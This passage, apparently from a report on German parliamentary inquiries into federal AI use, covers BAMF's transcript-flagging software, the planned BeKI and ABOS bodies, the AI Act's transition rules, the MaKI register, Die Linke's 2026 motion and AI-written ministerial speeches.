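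The questioners also asked about an evaluation for bias and misinterpretation. In August 2022 the government replied that the system was not yet in use throughout BAMF, and that it planned regular evaluations once it was. By May 2023 the Bundesregierung could report that BAMF's staff and contractors were continuously monitoring two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged passages that really are relevant. If it is low, caseworkers get many false alarms.
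- **Sensitivity** is the share of relevant passages that the program finds. BAMF monitored this only "as far as possible", presumably because someone would have to read complete transcripts to discover what the program had missed.

The answer includes no values for either measure. The monitoring is also hard to reconcile with the interior ministry's later statement that BAMF records no error rate, because the share of false alarms follows directly from the precision. Perhaps BAMF measured precision on test data and not in daily use, but neither answer includes this detail. Even a good overall figure would not rule out bias, since the program could produce more false alarms for applicants from some countries than for others. To check for this, BAMF would have to compare the groups.

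The 2023 table also shows that BAMF had not applied a risk-class model to the program. BAMF planned intensive training for caseworkers before the general rollout. The program was still on the list in July 2024.

### BeKI, ABOS and the other new bodies

When the questioners asked who would assess such systems in future, the government pointed to bodies it was still planning, including BeKI and ABOS, the subjects of Domscheit-Berg's written question 83. The government described BeKI as an "advisory and evaluation centre" for the civilian administration of the federal government and the states (Länder). ABOS was to cover the security authorities. The questioners later added two other projects, an AI competence centre announced in the government's data strategy and KIPITZ, an AI platform run by ITZBund.

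| Project | August 2022 | May 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeKI | Under consideration | Unfinished | Unfinished, first services in a pilot phase |
| ABOS | Under consideration | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Competence centre | Not in the answer | Unfinished | In operation since June 2023 |
| KIPITZ | Not in the answer | Not in the answer | Pilot across ministries in preparation |

By 2024, BeKI's name no longer included the word "evaluation". When the questioners used the old name, the federal government replied that it assumed they meant the "advisory centre" for AI. It described BeKI as a central contact point that would coordinate AI projects in the federal administration. A project group in the interior ministry was preparing the centre and trying out the first services. Coordination can prevent ministries from buying the same thing twice, but it is a different task from checking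 whether a system is safe or fair. In its answer, the government did not list evaluation among BeKI's tasks or explain the change of name.

ABOS made the least visible progress of the four projects. In July 2024 the government said it was still examining and setting up the office, particularly in view of the AI Act, and otherwise referred to its earlier answers, including the one to written question 83. ABOS is the project most clearly meant for assessment, and it would cover the systems parliament learns least about.

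The competence centre opened as a separate unit of the Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints identity cards and passports. KIPITZ is a tool for staff and has no supervisory role. Staff can use it to summarise, translate and generate text with language models, or to ask questions about a document, and they have to check the results themselves.

The questioners had asked for each project's staff, budget and organisation, and how its tasks differed from the other projects' tasks. The government gave no figures for staff or money, and on the division of tasks it referred to its descriptions of the individual projects. It was still examining who would supervise compliance with the AI Act. The questioners also asked whether Germany would do something similar to the United States, which had just required its federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the government was examining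 that too.

Coordination with the states was equally loose. In 2022 and 2023 the government knew of no joint body devoted solely to the use and risks of AI. It named a working group on machine learning in the statistical offices as an example of how existing bodies deal with the subject.

### What the AI Act requires of systems already in use

Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues argued in 2023 and 2024 that all this was urgent because the AI Act would leave systems already in use unregulated. That is only partly right. Article 111 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, generally exempts high-risk systems in service before August 2026 from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that. But if such systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and the authorities that use them must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. The Act's bans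 on certain practices, which took effect in February 2025, also cover older systems.

The questioners were therefore right that federal authorities could keep using older high-risk systems for years without meeting the new requirements, but wrong that this would last indefinitely. The Act does, however, permanently exempt systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of their age. This exemption likely covers much of what the intelligence services use.

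For other authorities, much depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, so the empty and "not applied" cells in the 2023 table matter. One example is the software used by BAMF, the migration office. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to assess the security risk posed by a person who has entered the country. BAMF could argue that its program only marks passages and does not assess anyone. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human assessment, but not if they profile people. The questioners had already asked in 2022 what would happen to BAMF's systems if they turned out to be high-risk. The Bundesregierung replied that it would adapt them where a change in the law made this necessary.

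## How the answers were publicised and criticised, and what followed

Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues responded to the government's answers in the preambles to their next inquiries, which are the source of the criticism described here. They reduced each list to one number, which had passed 200 by the time their successors wrote the 2025 preamble, and contrasted it with the expert recommendations on risk that the government had not applied. The contrast is effective, but a program that estimates the age of fish counts as much towards the number as face recognition does. The number therefore shows how widespread AI is in the administration but very little about how dangerous it is.

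The arguments changed somewhat from round to round. In the 2023 inquiry, which the federal government answered that May, the questioners called for monitoring of high-risk and state uses of AI, more public debate, and a bigger role for researchers and civil society. In 2024 they put more weight on dependence, arguing that people often have no alternative to a public authority, so side effects of its software can be serious. They also argued that without transparency, acceptance of AI and trust in state institutions would fall.

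The government did not address this criticism in 2024, and its introductory remarks were mostly about secrecy. After the July answer, Domscheit-Berg submitted another written question about BeKI, number 43 in Drucksache 20/13684.

### A Dutch model and a German marketplace

The questioners' most concrete demand was a public AI register, a list of the AI systems that state bodies use. In 2024 they cited the Netherlands, which has had a nationwide register since 2022, as proof that a government can be more open. With such a register, nobody would need a parliamentary inquiry to find out which systems exist. They asked whether Germany planned a register for all levels of government, for federal authorities only, or none.

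The federal government did not choose between the three options. It replied that a BeKI pilot project was developing a "marketplace of AI possibilities" (Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, or MaKI) to match ministries and authorities with suitable applications. The project was also taking a transparency register into account.

A marketplace and a register overlap, but they serve different readers. Authorities describe their software on a marketplace so that other authorities can reuse it, while a register is for citizens, journalists and members of parliament. An authority has good reason to advertise a translation tool that others could adopt, but much less reason to list a system that only it can use and that might attract criticism.

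The marketplace is now online and open to the public. In *Pilotprojekt Öffnung des KI-Marktplatzes des Bundes für Länder und Kommunen* (2024), the IT-Planungsrat, the council in which the federal government and the states coordinate their IT, presents a pilot to open the marketplace to states and municipalities. Five states and some municipalities took part. Busse, Pruin and colleagues described the marketplace in *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (September 2025) as both a matching platform and a transparency register for all three levels of government.

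The federal government refers to the marketplace for each system's purpose, technique, data, type of result and risk class under the AI Act. In 2025 the government addressed suppliers, costs, tenders, copyright, energy use and the pay of data workers in separate annexes, which suggests that the marketplace does not cover them. The digital ministry, created in 2025, requires a second person to take part in registration and makes users responsible for keeping their entries correct and up to date (BMDS, 2026), so the quality of an entry depends largely on the authority that wrote it.

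It is less clear whether authorities have to enter their systems in the register. In 2025 Sonja Lemke and her colleagues called the register voluntary and asked whether the government planned a complete and compulsory one. The government did not answer yes or no, but pointed to rules for entering systems that the ministries had agreed among themselves. These rules allow exceptions for security and secrecy, which implies that authorities should normally register a system, but the government named no legal duty to do so and no consequence for leaving one out.

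In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, a March 2026 statement on the bill to implement the AI Act, Pia Sombetzki (2026) of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch called for a compulsory federal register for all authorities. The Dutch register had also started without a legal duty to publish, so copying it would not in itself have met this demand.

The number of AI systems counted depends heavily on which bodies report them. In a 2025 paper, the Bundestag's research service counted 63 registered systems for energy and the environment, 60 for research and 32 for public administration, most likely based on the marketplace. The environment agency UBA alone had registered 48, and the federal employment agency 15. In July 2024, the environment ministry and all its agencies had reported only 11 systems to parliament, and the employment agency was not in the table. The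 UBA had probably registered projects that it had previously left out.

### The series under Sonja Lemke

Lemke's inquiry of October 2025, Drucksache 21/2310, reuses the old title and much of the preamble. Like the 2024 preamble, it gives a wrong date for the previous round, January 2024 instead of June. The inquiry is longer, with 20 numbered questions and 43 lettered ones. Lemke and her colleagues asked whether agencies had weighed a system's cost against its purpose, considered alternatives with less risk of discrimination, or checked whether another authority already had something suitable. They also asked how agencies had examined the risk to particular groups, such as women, Black people and people with disabilities. They dropped the question about briefings of the oversight committees.

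The new coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD had promised an "administrative revolution" with the help of AI. The questioners pointed to draft laws that would let the Federal Police and the BKA use AI in investigations and train it on real data. They also complained that Germany had not yet designated the authorities to enforce the AI Act, although the deadline had passed in August.

The digital ministry answered for the government on 21 November 2025, in Drucksache 21/2892. The main text gives no total, so there is no official update to the earlier figure of over 200. The government referred to the marketplace for what the systems do and how they work. The annexes cover only systems listed in the marketplace as in operation, planned or at the proof-of-concept stage.

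This saves the ministries work, and a register they keep current can be more useful than a table that soon goes out of date. But parliament loses a permanent record. A Drucksache stays as it was published, so anyone comparing the lists of 2022, 2023 and 2024 can see which systems disappeared. An authority can change or delete its entry on a website, so a link to the marketplace does not preserve the entries of November 2025 for such a comparison.

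For nine of the 20 questions, the government refused to disclose anything about the police and intelligence services beyond what was in its answers. It now extended this refusal to the whole defence ministry and its agencies. It argued that potential opponents could use a detailed picture of the military's AI to judge its readiness and prepare attacks. This concern is plausible for weapons and reconnaissance, but the refusal also covers the ministry's office software. Earlier, in May 2023, the government had published the supplier and price of the ministry's crisis forecasting system.

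The government avoided the question in some of its other replies. For example, Lemke and her colleagues asked which applications it had stopped because the AI Act bans them. The government replied that the administration uses no banned applications, but did not say whether it had stopped any.

The answer gave more detail about funding than earlier ones had. BeKI had 2.4 million euros in the 2025 budget, and the draft for 2026 provided the same amount. The competence centre at the Bundesdruckerei had received about 9.5 million euros for 2024 and spent another 1.3 million by February 2025. It had supervised eight projects, mostly to make generative AI usable. The government repeated its July 2024 statements about ABOS word for word. It no longer promised risk models of its own, since each authority now classifies its systems under the AI Act.

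### A motion based on the answers

A Kleine Anfrage can only obtain information. In March 2026 Die Linke tried to turn the results into policy with a motion (Drucksache 21/4758), which asks the Bundestag to adopt a position and call on the government to act. *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026) cited seven Drucksachen from the series, from the first answer of January 2022 to that of November 2025, as evidence that the administration was using more and more AI. As an opposition party, Die Linke needed other parties' votes to pass the motion.

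The motion goes well beyond the administration. Among other things, it calls for payment for artists whose work companies use to train AI, limits on new data centres and no weakening of the AI Act. For the federal administration, Lemke and colleagues demanded:

- a precise risk assessment of every AI application in use
- a public register that includes these assessments
- no applications that carry a risk of racist, sexist or ableist discrimination
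- no generative AI in public relations, and as little as possible elsewhere

Another demand concerns AI in sensitive areas such as partly autonomous decision-making, but the sentence stating it has no verb in the preliminary version of the motion. The demand was presumably for a ban, because Die Linke writes in the explanatory notes that it wants to exclude AI entirely from areas that are especially sensitive for fundamental rights.

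The demand for risk assessments rests on a claim by Lemke and colleagues that the November 2025 answer shows the government does not consistently comply with the AI Act. They complained that agencies rated all their applications as low or minimal risk, even chatbots, which the Act puts in a higher class, and that some applications had no rating.

The point about chatbots is partly about labels. The Act does not treat an ordinary chatbot as high-risk, but it requires that people know they are talking to a machine. Many summaries of the Act call this "limited risk", a level above "minimal". An agency that uses the lower label but still informs users does little harm. The missing ratings are a more serious problem, because an agency that has not classified a system cannot know which of the Act's duties apply to it.

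The proposed ban on any system with a risk of discrimination would be hard to apply. Lemke and colleagues themselves wrote that bias in the training data of language models can hardly be ruled out, so the ban, taken literally, would exclude nearly all such models, including the translation and transcription tools they considered sensible.

### The digital minister's speeches

The next inquiry was about the government's use of AI to write its own texts. On 13 June 2026 the weekly newspaper Die Zeit reported that AI had written at least one speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in full, and probably whole passages of others, including four speeches to the Bundestag. The newspaper FAZ removed a guest article by the minister from its website because its rules forbid AI-generated text in original contributions. Handelsblatt temporarily took down another article to check it.

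Lemke and her colleagues asked which speeches and articles AI had helped write, which models the ministry had used, with what prompts, and what its files showed. In Drucksache 21/7443 of 31 July, the Bundesregierung (2026) named no speech, model or prompt. It described prompts and the extent of AI use as interim results of internal work and said it had no further information. It also said the minister was open about using AI, and referred to interviews and a statement on the ministry's website.

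Both sides relied on the same guidelines for AI in the federal administration, which the interior ministry had published in 2025. The questioners quoted a passage that recommends openness about AI, especially in communication with the public. The government cited another passage, under which staff normally need not label a text once a person has checked it. It added that this is consistent with the AI Act, which does exempt texts that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. But that exemption concerns labels for readers, so it does not explain why the ministry could not tell parliament which speeches AI had helped to write.

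The questioners also asked whether the government could rule out that externally hosted AI had processed internal or classified documents. The government referred them to its description of KIPITZ, which runs in ITZBund's own data centres, sends no data to outside providers and may process documents marked VS-NfD. This shows that staff have a safe option, but not that they always use it. An annex lists the rules of individual authorities, which differ considerably:

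| Authority | Rules on the use of AI |
|---|---|
| Environment ministry | No AI on external servers, staff use an in-house assistant called KIRAS |
| Finance ministry | KIPITZ, and public AI services only for public data and without logging in |
| Customs | Only the systems prescribed for customs |
| Geosciences institute BGR | No AI of any kind without suitable training |
| Research ministry | External services, federal services and self-hosted AI allowed under an internal policy |
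| Digital ministry | No additional rules listed, only training courses |

The last row is striking because the digital ministry coordinates AI for the whole administration and its minister's speeches had prompted the inquiry. The general guidelines also apply to the ministry, but they are only recommendations.

### Limits on automated decisions

Other parties were asking similar questions by then. In the summer of 2026 the right-wing party AfD asked which administrative decisions the government would never leave to AI. The Bundesregierung's reply, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), was published on 27 August. It answers inquiry 21/7753, although the page headers give the number as 20/7753.

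The government named no excluded areas of its own and referred to existing law. Apart from the AI Act's list of banned practices, the main limit is section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. The section does not cover software that only prepares a decision for an official, as most of the administrative systems in Domscheit-Berg's lists do. For the systems that help to establish facts, set priorities or draft decisions, the government again referred to the marketplace.

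The AfD also asked how the government would prevent officials from simply approving whatever a machine proposes. The government cited Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. If agencies rate all their systems as low or minimal risk, as Lemke and colleagues reported, the article does not apply to any of them.
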